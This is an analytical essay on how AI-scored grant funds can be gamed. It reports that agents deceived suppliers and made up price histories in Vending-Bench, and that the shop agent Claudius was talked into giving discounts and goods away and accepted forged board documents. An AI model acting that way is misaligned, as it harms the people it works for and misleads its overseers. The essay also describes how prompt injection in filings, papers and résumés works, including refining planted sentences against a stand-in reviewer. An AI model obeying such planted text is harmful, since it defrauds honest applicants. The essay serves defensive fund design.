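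Elliott called the hidden text an audit of whether the court relied on AI. *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the court does not use AI to process documents, so the text could not have influenced the court through a model. It could have misled the opposing lawyers if they had asked a model for a summary. Spader objected to the secrecy. The other side cannot answer a message hidden from it. The audit defence is also weak because an honest test could have used a harmless request, but Elliott's text asked for a result in Elliott's favour.

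A Brazilian court had already fined two lawyers over similar white text. According to Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections* (2026), the text told the court's AI to review their petition without challenging it. Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection* reports that the court's own AI flagged the text and that the fine came to $16,000. In the other case a person caught the attempt, and nobody knows how many filings have got past both people and software.

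Researchers have also hidden instructions in their papers to influence AI reviewers. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) lists 18 such papers, all posted online before publication. Ten contained instructions to give a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The other three contained detailed instructions on what to praise.

### How much a planted sentence gains

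Those researchers may have gained little from their hidden prompts. When *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested one of them, the model ignored the request to leave out weaknesses. It also rated the paper very highly without the hidden text, so the request for praise had little room to raise the rating.

Other experiments found an effect. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* reports that hidden instructions raised the ratings given by several AI review systems and reduced the weaknesses they reported. *Give a Positive Review Only* (2025) found that a fixed hidden sentence raised scores, and that a sentence refined through repeated testing did so more reliably. To refine the sentence, the attacker has a stand-in AI reviewer assess the paper with the planted text. Another model rewrites the text based on that review, and the cycle repeats until the stand-in gives the paper 10 out of 10.

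A grant round resembles a ranking more than a single review, because the outcome depends on who finishes ahead of whom. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked two models to rank ten invented candidates for an IT support job. One résumé contained an extra sentence that either praised the candidate or ordered the model to rank the candidate first. All ten candidates were equally qualified in some rounds, while in others five had ten years of experience and five had only five. The table shows how many places the candidate with the extra sentence gained on average.

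| Candidate with the planted sentence | Type of sentence | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten equals | Praise | 4.2 | 0.6 |
| One of ten equals | Order | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| A weaker candidate in a mixed group | Praise | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| A weaker candidate in a mixed group | Order | 6.5 | 2.6 |

One of ten equally strong candidates starts at an average position of 5.5, so it can rise at most 4.5 places on average. On DeepSeek-V3.2, one planted sentence produced more than 90% of that maximum gain.

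The result for weaker candidates is more worrying. If a model ranks all five of them last, their average position is eighth, the worst possible. An average gain of 6.5 places therefore moves the weaker candidate to an average position of 1.5 or better, ahead of nearly all the stronger ones. Baxi and colleagues say that weaker candidates occasionally overtook stronger ones, but their figures imply that this happened in most rounds for direct orders to DeepSeek-V3.2.

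Both models are much less capable than the current leading models, and years of experience are a very simple measure of quality. But the planted sentences were also simple, and nobody had refined them.

Baxi and colleagues also found that the gain from planting the sentence was close to zero once about eight of the ten candidates had done it. This is partly arithmetic. Even if all eight finish ahead of the two honest candidates, their average position only improves from 5.5 to 4.5, while that of the honest two drops from 5.5 to 9.5. Widespread cheating therefore helps each cheat very little but can still ruin the chances of candidates who refuse, which gives them a reason to join in.

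### Why a grant fund is a hard case

Grant applicants have more reason to hijack the model than most people who write to the owner of an AI email assistant, because every applicant wants a grant. The fund also tells them all where to send their text and promises that the model will read it.

A successful attack on a model that scores applications is also harder to notice than Miyamura's calendar invitation, which got ChatGPT to send private email to a stranger. A filter could block that email, but a manipulated scoring model writes a 9 and a few sentences of reasons, just as it does for a good project.

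In the fund with fifty applications, suppose five applicants plant instructions that the AI obeys. They collect $50,000, and the other 45 compete for the remaining five grants. An honest applicant's chance of a grant falls from one in five to one in nine.

The fund can threaten to disqualify anyone it catches. An average applicant then risks a one-in-five chance of a grant, worth $2,000, to gain $8,000. If an attempt succeeds with probability s and the fund catches it with probability c, cheating pays when

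8,000 × s > 2,000 × c

The fund therefore has to catch more than four attempts for every one that succeeds. If only 0.5% succeed, catching a little over 2% makes cheating a bad bet. But this deters only applicants who have something to lose. Someone with a hopeless project loses nothing by being disqualified, and a grant to that project would waste the most money. Banning cheats from later rounds adds to the deterrent, provided they cannot return under a new name.

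### Four defences and their limits

Removing hidden text is the cheapest defence. A fund can take applications through a plain-text form, which discards colours, font sizes and layers, and a short program can delete invisible characters. If the fund needs PDFs, it can compare an image of each page with the text that software extracts from the file. Zhang and colleagues built a second detector that does this. It took 25 seconds and cost 1.3 cents per résumé, so checking fifty applications of similar length would cost about 65 cents.

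About 93% of that detector's flags were correct. In many of the false alarms, the model had reported visible text as hidden. The cheaper detector, which starts from simple rules, was also misled by watermarks and decorative lettering. If the fund disqualified people on a flag alone, an honest applicant who used an odd template could lose a grant, so somebody should look at the flagged passage first. Stripping hidden text also doesn't remove instructions in plain view.

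General-purpose detectors, which try to recognise planted instructions by their wording, should in principle catch those too. Zhang and colleagues tried three of them on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained hidden text. PromptGuard found five of the 100 and PromptArmor found seven. DataSentinel found 87, but it flagged more than nine in ten of all the résumés. The test was hard for these tools because most of the hidden text listed skills and experience, which read like the rest of a résumé. They may do better against hidden text that gives the AI instructions. An applicant can also run a publicly available detector and reword the text until it passes.

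A fund can have the model score each application on each criterion, and have a separate program that never sees the applicants' text add up the scores and pay the winners. *ResumeShield* (2026) proposes a defence called channel separation for résumé screening. Separating reading from acting removes much of the danger for an email assistant, where the harm comes from actions such as forwarding private messages. It helps less in a grant round, because the harm comes from the score itself. If the model obeys a planted instruction to give an application 10 on every criterion, the program will still use those scores to decide whom to pay.

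Separation still prevents worse harms, such as planted text redirecting a payment or emptying the treasury, as happened to Freysa. If the model also reads each application in a separate session, one applicant's text cannot change how it treats the others. Baxi and colleagues put all ten résumés in front of the model at once, which gave the planted sentence a chance to affect the whole ranking. The fund is better protected if the model extracts facts, such as a number of users or a link to released software, and a source other than the application confirms them. A planted sentence can then still produce a false claim, but the check may catch it.

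Developers also train models to ignore instructions in outside material, which is the only one of the four defences that deals with the cause. Models had improved a year after Sreeram Kannan predicted a quick fix, but the problem remained.

### How often attacks succeed on recent models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports that the model resisted planted instructions (prompt injection) at least as well as its predecessor, Fable 5, when writing code, using tools, operating a computer and browsing the web. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published later that month, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. It also reports that, in at least some circumstances, Opus 5.5 was more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions.

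How often planted instructions succeed depends heavily on the setting. In figures from earlier in 2026 reported by VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. An attacker allowed 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with extra safeguards switched on.

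Safeguards made a much larger difference for Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic tested as a web-browsing agent in May. They cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 31.5% to 0.5%, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*. Anthropic's safeguards include probes that check incoming material for planted instructions and, in some products, a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. A fund that runs a downloadable model on its own server has neither unless it builds them, and the classifier would have little to block if the model only writes scores.

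OpenAI's figures are hard to compare with these. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI tested only one setting for its April report on GPT-5.5, using attacks it already knew about.

None of these tests involved scoring grant applications. Scoring may be easier to manipulate, because neither the model nor a filter would flag a slightly generous score as dangerous. It may also be harder, because the fund knows exactly which text came from the applicant and can instruct the model to treat it as untrusted. To find out how often planted instructions work on its own system, a fund would have to plant some in test applications and see how the scores change.

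Suppose that it does, and finds that each attempt succeeds with probability p. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 39% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 92% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | Almost 100% |

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success and all fifty applicants try, the fund has a 22% chance of paying at least one cheat. Its expected loss is a quarter of one grant, or $2,500 out of $100,000. Some communities would accept that risk, since a tired committee also makes mistakes.

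The calculation is too reassuring in one respect, because real attempts are not independent. If the attempts in the test of Opus 4.6 had been independent, a success rate of 17.8% per attempt would have made a breach almost certain long before the 200th. The actual figure after 200 attempts was 78.6%, which suggests that some test cases were easy to attack and others withstood every attempt. A fund gives all its applications to the same model with the same instructions, so it may be a hard case or an easy one. If it is easy, a sentence that works for one applicant will probably work for everyone who copies it. The fund could go several rounds without a successful attack and then lose all ten grants at once.

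An applicant can also test a planted instruction before applying. Anyone can rent the same model, guess the fund's instructions to it, try 200 versions of a sentence, and submit the one that works best. The fund receives only one attempt, but if the guess was good, that attempt is far more likely to succeed than an untested one. Members may want the fund to publish its model and exact instructions so that they can judge whether the scoring is fair, but then applicants would no longer need to guess.

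Practice is less useful to applicants if the community changes the model between rounds, or scores every application with two models and investigates large disagreements. In the experiments by Baxi and colleagues, the sentence of praise that lifted a candidate four places on DeepSeek-V3.2 did almost nothing on GPT-4o-mini, so comparing the two scores would have exposed it. But the direct order moved candidates up on both models.

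## How can an applicant raise its score without any hidden instruction?

An applicant can influence the model without giving it any instructions. Buterin, who warned that people would demand all the money, also said that jailbreaking "is not a binary". AMBCrypto's *Why ‘info finance’ is the future, not ‘AI governance,’ per Vitalik Buterin* quotes the rest of his remark, which describes a milder trick: "the AI-facing equivalent of wearing a suit to look impressive and trustworthy" while defrauding people. This is harder to police than prompt injection because honest applicants also try to look impressive. A fund that disqualifies applicants for hiding white text in a document can hardly do the same to those who write well or hire a good editor.

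Once people have a reason to push a measure up, it stops being a good measure, a problem economists call Goodhart's law. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) illustrates it with school admissions. Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so an admissions office could count the books at home to predict which children will succeed. Parents who hear about this can buy books that nobody reads. Such gaming raises a score without raising the quality behind it. A clear and thorough grant application used to be some evidence of a careful team because writing one took time, but a language model can now produce one in a minute.

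### Text that models prefer

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *AI-AI Bias*, tested whether language models favour text that other language models wrote. In 2025 they published a larger experiment in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, using 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Each item had a human-written description, and five language models each wrote their own. The same five models then chose between the human's text and a model's text, seeing each pair in both orders. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, rebuilt the larger experiment's results from the public data.

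Across all the combinations in Żatuchin's tables, the models chose the model-written text an average of 78% of the time for products, 63% for films and 61% for papers. Human judges also compared some of the pairs, and they disagreed sharply with the models about products.

| Who wrote the product description | How often the five models chose it over the human's | How often people did |
|---|---|---|
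| GPT-4 | 77% to 95% | 36% |
| GPT-3.5 | 55% to 76% | 29% |

Both texts described the same product, so the model should have chosen each about half the time. A grant round compares different projects, and a strong project in plain prose may still beat a weak one written in the style the model tends to pick. The bias matters most when two projects are about equally good, as they often are around tenth place.

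Grant applications are probably more like paper abstracts than advertisements, and the evidence of bias is weaker for abstracts. In the 2024 version, human judges picked GPT-4's abstract 167 times and the original 88 times, or 65% of the time when they had a preference. The eight models tested picked GPT-4's abstract 73% of the time on average. Laurito and colleagues called the result for papers inconclusive because GPT-4 may write better abstracts than scientists. The human judges were a small group of research assistants.

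Exaggeration does not seem to explain the models' preference for model-written text. In the 2024 experiment, one prompt asked for a product description that would attract buyers, and another left out both that request and the product's title. Models chose GPT-4's text about 83% of the time in both cases. Length can't explain much of the result for abstracts either, because the researchers told the models to match the length of the originals. Without that limit, the model-written abstracts were two to three times as long, which the researchers thought would make the comparison unfair. One possible cause is familiarity. Żatuchin cites work by Wataoka and colleagues, who found that models give higher scores to text they can easily predict, whoever wrote it.

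Żatuchin set out to test whether each model prefers its own writing to that of other models. The models chose their own text about two percentage points more often than their general tastes and the quality of the text would predict, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The data would almost certainly have revealed a difference of five points. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and so has a commercial interest in the answer, but anyone can repeat the calculation from the public counts.

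Because different models give high scores to the same kind of prose, applicants don't need to know which model the fund uses. Comparing two models' scores is a defence against planted instructions, but it does little against polished writing. If both models score that writing highly, their scores will agree and nobody will investigate.

These five models date from 2024 or earlier, and the leading models of late 2026 may have stronger or weaker preferences. Some newer evidence suggests that different models' preferences overlap. Żatuchin reports that Wu and colleagues (2026) worked out rules for what kinds of web content Gemini, GPT and Claude prefer, and found that the three share 79% to 84% of those rules.

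### First on the list

A model that compares two applications may also choose one because of where it appears. In the 27 runs where Żatuchin could check this, the model chose the first text between 11% and 92% of the time. In the median run, position decided 40% of the pairs, meaning that the model chose the same position, first or second, after the two texts were swapped.

A strong tendency to pick the first text can also hide other biases. Laurito and colleagues give the example of a model that automatically picks the first text 80% of the time. In the other 20% of cases, it compares the texts and chooses the AI-written one 90% of the time. Because the researchers show each pair in both orders, the automatic choices split evenly, and the AI-written text wins 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58% of the time, which understates the model's 90% preference when it compares the texts.

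An applicant can exploit its position in a comparison only if the order is predictable, such as alphabetical or by date of arrival. The fund can address this by running each comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time, and counting a draw if the winner changes. For a tournament like the one at Stanford Impact Labs, doubling the number of matches would cost at most about $200 more.

A fund can measure other biases in its model by making altered copies of old applications that add no new facts about the project. One copy is twice as long, another replaces every "may" with "will", and a third mentions a famous university that has "shown interest". If a copy scores higher than the original, the model is rewarding length, confidence or a famous name. The fund should repeat the test whenever it changes models.

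### A shopkeeper that could not say no

Some applicants will be able to argue with the AI, for example if a fund lets them answer the AI's questions or ask it to reconsider. The best-known trials of this kind involve shops rather than grants. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, put an AI agent nicknamed Claudius in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius, a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack.

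Customers soon talked Claudius into discounts. It offered 25% off to Anthropic employees, who by one employee's estimate were 99% of its customers. When that employee questioned the discount, Claudius agreed with the criticism and announced that it would drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It also gave away some items, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube, and the shop lost money. It did refuse requests that were plainly wrong, such as orders for sensitive goods and requests for instructions on making harmful substances. A grant applicant who wants an 8 instead of a 6 is only asking the model to be too generous, which is the kind of request Claudius granted.

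Anthropic then gave the shop newer models and better tools, including a record of what Claudius had paid for each item. It also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. Better instructions helped, but customers had also begun to tire of asking.

The AI manager was a poor check on Claudius, the AI shopkeeper. It refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many, and it tripled refunds and doubled store credit. Both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many weaknesses. Anthropic had more success with a procedure that required Claudius to research the price and delivery time before quoting either. A fund could similarly require its model to find the evidence for each criterion before scoring it.

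Claudius also accepted claims about what other people wanted. During a vote on the new chief executive's name, one employee said, without evidence, that their entire part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", and Claudius accepted this. The employee then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", after a colleague, and Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected chief executive. The people running the trial had to step in. An applicant to a community fund can just as easily write that hundreds of residents support a project.

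In November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* tried a similar machine in its newsroom. Joanna Stern's account, which To Vima republished, describes how nearly 70 journalists tried to empty it. One persuaded Claudius, over more than 140 messages, that it was a Soviet vending machine, and it declared a free-for-all. Another cited an invented company rule and told it to stop charging, and it cut every price to zero. The first version ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

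The second version, which had a newer model and the AI chief executive, resisted at first. Then a journalist produced a forged document stating that the business existed to bring "fun, joy and excitement" to the staff, and forged board minutes suspending the chief executive's powers. Both agents accepted the documents, and everything was free again. Anthropic said that the long conversation may have crowded out the agent's original goals, and that this model had fewer safeguards than its public models.

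Later agents have done better, at least at refusing requests. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a trial in which about 25 *Fortune* journalists tried to break an agent called Vendo. It rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper that named senior *Fortune* staff. But Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, expressed relief that the agent had not supplied illegal goods, so the letter was probably a test of forbidden requests. Claudius had passed such tests even while giving away tungsten, so a letter asking for a 15% discount would have been more informative.

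Newer models can bargain hard. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models deceived suppliers while running a simulated vending business, and that Opus made up price histories. This doesn't show whether they would resist a sympathetic customer, and a fund would not want an allocator that lies to applicants.

Unlike the journalists, most grant applicants submit a single document and cannot see the model's reaction and try again. A fund loses that protection if it lets applicants chat with the model that scores them. It could instead have one model collect the answers and pass only checked facts to a second model for scoring.

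### When polishing pays

Hardt and colleagues turned gaming into a mathematical problem that they call strategic classification. It is a game between a Jury, here the fund, and a Contestant, here the applicant. The Jury goes first and publishes a rule f, which gives +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. The Contestant has true features x but can present different features y, at a cost of c(x, y). The Contestant's payoff is

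f(y) − c(x, y)

Going from rejection to acceptance raises f from −1 to +1, a gain of 2. A Contestant facing rejection therefore looks for the lowest-cost y that the rule accepts, and switches to it if the cost is less than 2. The Jury wants its decisions to match what the Contestants deserved before they changed anything.

Suppose a fund pays a $10,000 grant to everyone who scores at least 70 out of 100, and each extra point costs an applicant $200 in editing, consultants and time. An applicant will then pay for up to 10,000 / 200 = 50 points. Someone with a true score of 60 spends $2,000 and comes out $8,000 ahead. Someone with a true score of 20 needs all 50 points, spends $10,000 and breaks even. Hardt and colleagues assume that an applicant who would only break even doesn't bother. Everyone with a true score above 20 and below 70 can profit from polishing their application, so the fund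 ends up paying for projects with true scores as low as 21.

The calculation counts the whole grant as profit, which is correct only for a fraudster who plans to do no work. Unless it uses its own money, a group that will spend $8,000 of the grant on its project has $2,000 left to polish its application, enough to raise its score by ten points. Applicants who plan to do the least for the community therefore have the most money to spend on polishing.

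The Jury can offset polishing by raising its cut-off score. If applicants can profitably add up to 50 points, a published cut-off of 120 would admit only those with a true score above 70. But the scale stops at 100, and a cut-off of 100 would still admit everyone with a true score above 50. To keep out projects below 70 at that cut-off, the fund would have to make 30 points cost as much as the grant, either by raising the price of a point to $333 or by cutting the grant to $6,000. A higher cut-off also costs good applicants money, since with a cut-off of 120, an applicant with a true score of 75 would have to spend $9,000 on polish to win $10,000.

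Hardt and colleagues prove that a computer can learn a nearly optimal rule from past examples if the cost of a change has a simple form. Buying books is one such case, because moving from 50 books to 100 costs the price of the extra books. For more complicated costs, even finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that even a rule which no small adjustment could improve may be impractical to find. A fund with a single cut-off can do the calculation by hand, but a fund with twenty criteria, which applicants can polish separately or in combination, shouldn't expect software to find a rule that applicants can't game.

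In the fund with fifty applications, the ten highest scores win, so there is no fixed cut-off. When one applicant polishes its application, the others need higher scores to win, so no applicant can safely stop polishing while the others continue. If all fifty each spend $1,000 and gain the same number of points, the same ten projects win as before, and the applicants have together spent $50,000 to compete for $100,000.

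### Who loses

A volunteer group writing in its second language may need far more time and help to gain a point by polishing its application than an organisation with a professional grant writer. The next table compares two applicants for a $10,000 grant. One pays $200 for each added point and the other pays $500, so the first can profitably add up to 50 points and the second up to 20. The table shows the true score each needs to win the grant at a profit.

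| Published cut-off | Polish costs $200 a point | Polish costs $500 a point |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | Above 20 | Above 50 |
| 90 | Above 40 | Above 70 |
| 100 | Above 50 | Above 80 |

With a cut-off of 90, the fund judges the volunteers correctly but still funds mediocre work by the professionals. If it raises the cut-off to 100, it rejects volunteers with a true score of 75 while accepting professionals with 55. No single cut-off is right for both groups, and raising it to counter the applicants who polish most does the most harm to those least able to polish.

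Cheap language models could narrow this gap, since they help most with the writing that volunteers used to find hard. Laurito and colleagues fear instead that if models favour model-written text, paying for access to a model will become a "tax" on taking part, and people who write for themselves will lose out. A subscription costs only a few dollars a month, which is little compared with a $10,000 grant. But the models in their experiment favoured GPT-4's product descriptions much more than GPT-3.5's, so applicants with the best model may keep an advantage over those with a free one.

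The fund can have one model rewrite all the applications in the same plain style before another model scores them, so that applicants don't need to do this themselves to compete. Żatuchin cites an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2025) in which putting two answers into one style reduced a model's preference for its own answer by a third to a half. Much of the preference therefore remains. A rewrite can also lose facts, so applicants should see the new version before the fund scores it.

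### Criteria that are harder to game

In the model, changing the criteria often is one of several ways to make polishing less profitable. It works best against gaming that applicants can reuse across rounds. An applicant who can use the same inflated track record in four rounds stands to win $40,000 rather than $10,000, and at $200 a point can afford 200 points instead of 50. New criteria each round remove that advantage. They do little about polished prose, because applicants rewrite that every time anyway. They also punish honest investment. A team that spends two years improving its software's security because the fund rewards security will be rightly annoyed if the next round rewards something else.

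Another way is to rely on evidence that is hard to fake. If faking each point costs $1,000, an applicant can profitably add only ten, and a cut-off of 70 keeps out everyone with a true score of 60 or below. Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. A spammer can easily reword a message but cannot remove the link to a malicious site without defeating the message's purpose. The researchers' approach classified messages more accurately than a standard method, even when there was little gaming and they had misjudged how hard it was.

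The best evidence for a grant fund is easy for an honest applicant to provide and hard for a fraud to fake. For example, the fund could ask for the names of five users to telephone, which a team with real users can supply but a team without any could supply only by recruiting accomplices. An independent audit is less suitable because it costs an honest team as much as anyone else, and it brings back the problem of unequal costs. Counts of downloads, followers or small donations are only as reliable as the fund's defences against fake accounts, though they may look objective.

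The most attractive option is to choose criteria that an applicant can meet only by improving the project. In Hardt and colleagues' model every change is worthless, like the unread books, but some changes in real life are useful. If a fund gives points for software that passes a public set of tests, rather than for a statement about commitment to quality, some of the money that applicants spend on winning will benefit users. A fund can check a criterion by working out the easiest way to satisfy it and asking whether it would be pleased if every applicant did that.

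Few criteria pass that check completely. Programmers can write code that passes the tests and does little else. Paying for finished work, as the Token Engineering Commons did, reduces the influence of impressive promises, but it excludes people who cannot work for months without pay. A fund that rewards only what it can verify will also neglect projects whose value is hard to measure, such as a neighbourhood choir.

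### Secret or published rules

The fund could also keep its criteria secret, so that applicants don't know what to polish. Organisations often defend secret scoring rules this way, notably in credit scoring. Hardt and colleagues argue that secrecy is not a robust solution, because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the decisions. If a fund secretly requires 1,000 users, anyone can sort last year's applicants by number of users and see where the winners begin. But Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that some good rules may work only if they are secret.

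Keeping the criteria secret offers even less protection when the scorer is a language model. Applicants can guess that it gives higher scores to fluent, well-organised text, whatever the criteria are, and use a similar model to write it.

Applicants also have a fair claim to know the rules. A group that has tested its software carefully may not mention this if it doesn't know testing counts. Someone with a friend on the committee will find out, so secrecy can give insiders an advantage. If the criteria are secret, neither rejected applicants nor the members whose money it is can tell whether the fund applied them. Bad criteria are also likely to last longer if nobody outside the fund can see them. Hardt and colleagues note that regulation sometimes requires transparency where the public interest is at stake.

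A fund can publish part of its method. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) studies the case where applicants know only that the real rule is one of several, and proves that finding the best set of possible rules to reveal is NP-hard in general. A simpler compromise is for the fund to publish its criteria, their weights and the evidence it will accept before the round, but not the exact instructions or the name of the model. Applicants then know what work counts but cannot test drafts on the exact system that will score them. After the round, the fund publishes the rest and gives each applicant its scores and the reasons for them. It then changes the model and rewrites the instructions before the next round.

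Secrecy is easiest to justify for criteria that applicants can satisfy with words alone, but a fund would do better to drop many of those. It has good reason to publish criteria that reward real improvement, because applicants can't improve their projects to meet a rule they have never seen.

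## How can many accounts or many AI agents capture an allocation?

An applicant who polishes an application or plants instructions in it is trying to raise a single score. People can also gain by posing as many applicants, donors or voters, and language models have made parts of this much easier. When community members let AI agents vote for them, one well-written proposal may sway hundreds of agents at once.

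### One donor with a hundred accounts

Quadratic funding, which tops up donations from a matching pool, is especially vulnerable to Sybil attacks, in which one person poses as many. If a donor gives a project $100 from one account, the project gets no match. If the same donor opens 100 accounts and gives $1 from each, the formula sets the project's total funding at (100 × √1)² = $10,000, including a $9,900 match.

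The project won't receive the full $9,900, because Gitcoin scales all the matches down to fit the pool. Suppose the pool is $10,000 and ten honest projects have earned matches of $1,000 each. The attacker's claim raises the total to $19,900, so every match shrinks by about half. The attacker's project gets $4,975, and each honest project gets $503 instead of $1,000. An attacker who owns the project also gets the $100 in donations back. Most Gitcoin rounds cap the share of the pool that one project can take, according to *Fair Decisions through Plurality*. A 10% cap would limit this attacker to $1,000, unless the attacker entered several projects.

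Gitcoin's *Leveling the Field* describes a suspected case from a real round. A project called Crypto Babes Club had 207 donors, whose wallets were all created around the same time. The donors gave similar amounts and supported no other project. If each had given $1, the formula would have turned $207 into $42,849 before scaling.

A matching formula that uses only donation records can't be completely Sybil-proof if it ever adds money to donations. *Our Sybil Resistance Strategy for GG20*, a plan by Joel_m and umarkhaneth for Gitcoin's 20th round, gives a short proof. Suppose a formula is Sybil-proof, meaning that nobody ever gains by splitting a donation between accounts. Alice and Bob are real donors, but their donations look exactly like those of one person with two accounts, so the formula must treat them like a single donor who gave the same total. The same argument merges that donor with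 the next one, and so on until only one donor remains, who earns no match.

Organisers therefore need other evidence about who the donors are. Gitcoin used to ask donors to link accounts from other services, which many found difficult. For the 20th round, it planned to use a model that compares each wallet's history with the histories of known people and known fakes. This requires almost no effort from donors, but one forum member worried that a community new to Ethereum would have too little history to qualify for matching. Joel_m and umarkhaneth also warned that the model might look effective only because nobody had had a chance to game it yet.

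Splitting works on votes too. Under quadratic voting, a wallet with 10,000 tokens gets only the square root of that number, or 100 votes. Supporters of the rule argue that transaction fees discourage large holders from spreading their tokens over many wallets. Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Concave is the New Linear*, prove that such fees cannot stop a wealthy attacker. If each wallet costs a fixed fee c, the attacker does best by leaving tokens worth c in each one. Half the tokens then go on fees, and an attacker who starts with a tokens gets about

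votes = a / (2√c)

| Tokens | Votes from one wallet | Votes after splitting, fee of 1 token | Votes after splitting, fee of 4 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 500,000 | 250,000 |

An attacker who has 100 times another member's tokens and splits them evenly across 100 wallets gets 100 times the votes, which quadratic voting is meant to prevent. Honest members who keep their tokens in one wallet still get votes equal to only the square root of their tokens. A steeply rising fee for each extra wallet might work, but the DAO would have to know which wallets belong to the same person to charge it.

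Bennett and colleagues replayed 50 recent proposals from five large DAOs under quadratic voting. Splitting tokens across many wallets multiplied an attacker's votes by a factor of 1,172 to 4,039. On Uniswap, about $75,000 in tokens and fees would have captured a vote with $300 million at stake, while the same budget in one wallet would have bought 1/259 of the votes needed. Nobody carried out these attacks, and the model includes only the costs that the blockchain itself imposes.

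### Real people who coordinate

Identity checks don't stop real people from agreeing to help each other. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) describes such a deal between two project owners. Suppose each has $100 and the matching pool is unlimited. If both give only to their own projects, neither earns a match. If each gives $50 to both projects, each project receives (√50 + √50)² = $200, so both owners double their money. The deal depends on trust, because an owner whose partner gives nothing back is left with $50. But owners who meet again every round and can see each other's donations on a public blockchain can punish a partner who cheats.

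The possible gain also grows with the amount contributed. *Pairwise coordination subsidies* points out that, under the plain formula, two people who each put a large sum into a fake project can claim a match as large as the two sums combined.

Voters can make similar deals. Optimism, a blockchain network that rewards projects for past work, doesn't let its voters split their votes among wallets. But *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) shows that under quadratic voting, two voters with different favourites can still gain by each dividing their votes equally between the two projects. Each project then gets √2 times as much support, or about 41% more.

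Matching rules can discount donors who behave alike. Quadratic funding in effect pays a project a bonus for every pair of its donors. The 100 accounts that gave $1 each make 4,950 pairs, and each pair adds $2, for a total match of $9,900. An organiser can reduce the bonus for pairs who also tend to support the same other projects. Gitcoin's version is called connection-oriented cluster matching.

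Joel_m and umarkhaneth tested it on data from a round with just over 4,000 donors. For each project, they split the donations of each of its ten largest donors among up to 100 fake accounts, without adding money. Even with 1,000 fake accounts, a project gained at most 0.2 percentage points of the funding. They tried many ways of creating the accounts but acknowledge that a real attacker might find a better one.

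RadicalxChange, a group that designs voting and funding rules, found that two earlier discounting rules failed its technical test of collusion resistance, and developed the connection-oriented version to pass it. Even under a rule that passes, splitting a contribution among several accounts can sometimes attract more matching money, because a rule that always prevented this would add no matching money at all.

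The discount also affects people who have done nothing wrong. Gitcoin discusses four employees who donate in cooperation with their company. Their preferences are real, but their donations are not fully independent, so Gitcoin would match the donations less generously without treating the employees as fakes. Members of a neighbourhood choir who all support the same three local projects might lose matching money for the same reason. Gitcoin argues that the line between bad collusion and healthy cooperation is too unclear to enforce, so it is better to correct for both.

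There is a case for cluster matching even when nobody intends to cheat. If one project's founder has hundreds of friends who donate out of loyalty, the plain formula takes money from projects that benefit more people but have fewer loyal friends. Six of the eight volunteer round managers interviewed for *Fair Decisions through Plurality* complained that the plain formula favoured the most popular projects too heavily. In the first year and a half after cluster matching was introduced, 89% of Gitcoin's rounds used it, distributing just over $4 million. But the interviewers had designed cluster matching themselves, and they did not interview donors or applicants.

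Buterin and colleagues recommended auditing small groups that give large sums, with fines far larger than the fraud to make up for the cases that auditors miss. They considered collusion perhaps the greatest challenge for quadratic funding, because measures against it can also discourage people from building a community.

### Applications by the thousand

Before ChatGPT, someone could easily create fifty fake accounts but would have struggled to write a credible grant application for each. In Future Campus' *Research Grant System Teeters on the Cusp of an AI Hellscape* (2026), a researcher describes giving a free OpenAI writing tool the funder's criteria, some advice on good applications, and the title and aim of a failed bid. After about twenty more prompts, the tool produced a draft that the researcher thought could win funding with a little polishing. No funding panel tested that opinion,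 but the tool clearly saved labour.

RoRI's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* gives figures from 12 research funders. Applications rose by 17% between 2022 and 2024, and by 2025 they were 57% above the 2022 level, which implies growth of about a third in 2025 alone. The increase since 2022 ranged from 14% for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships.

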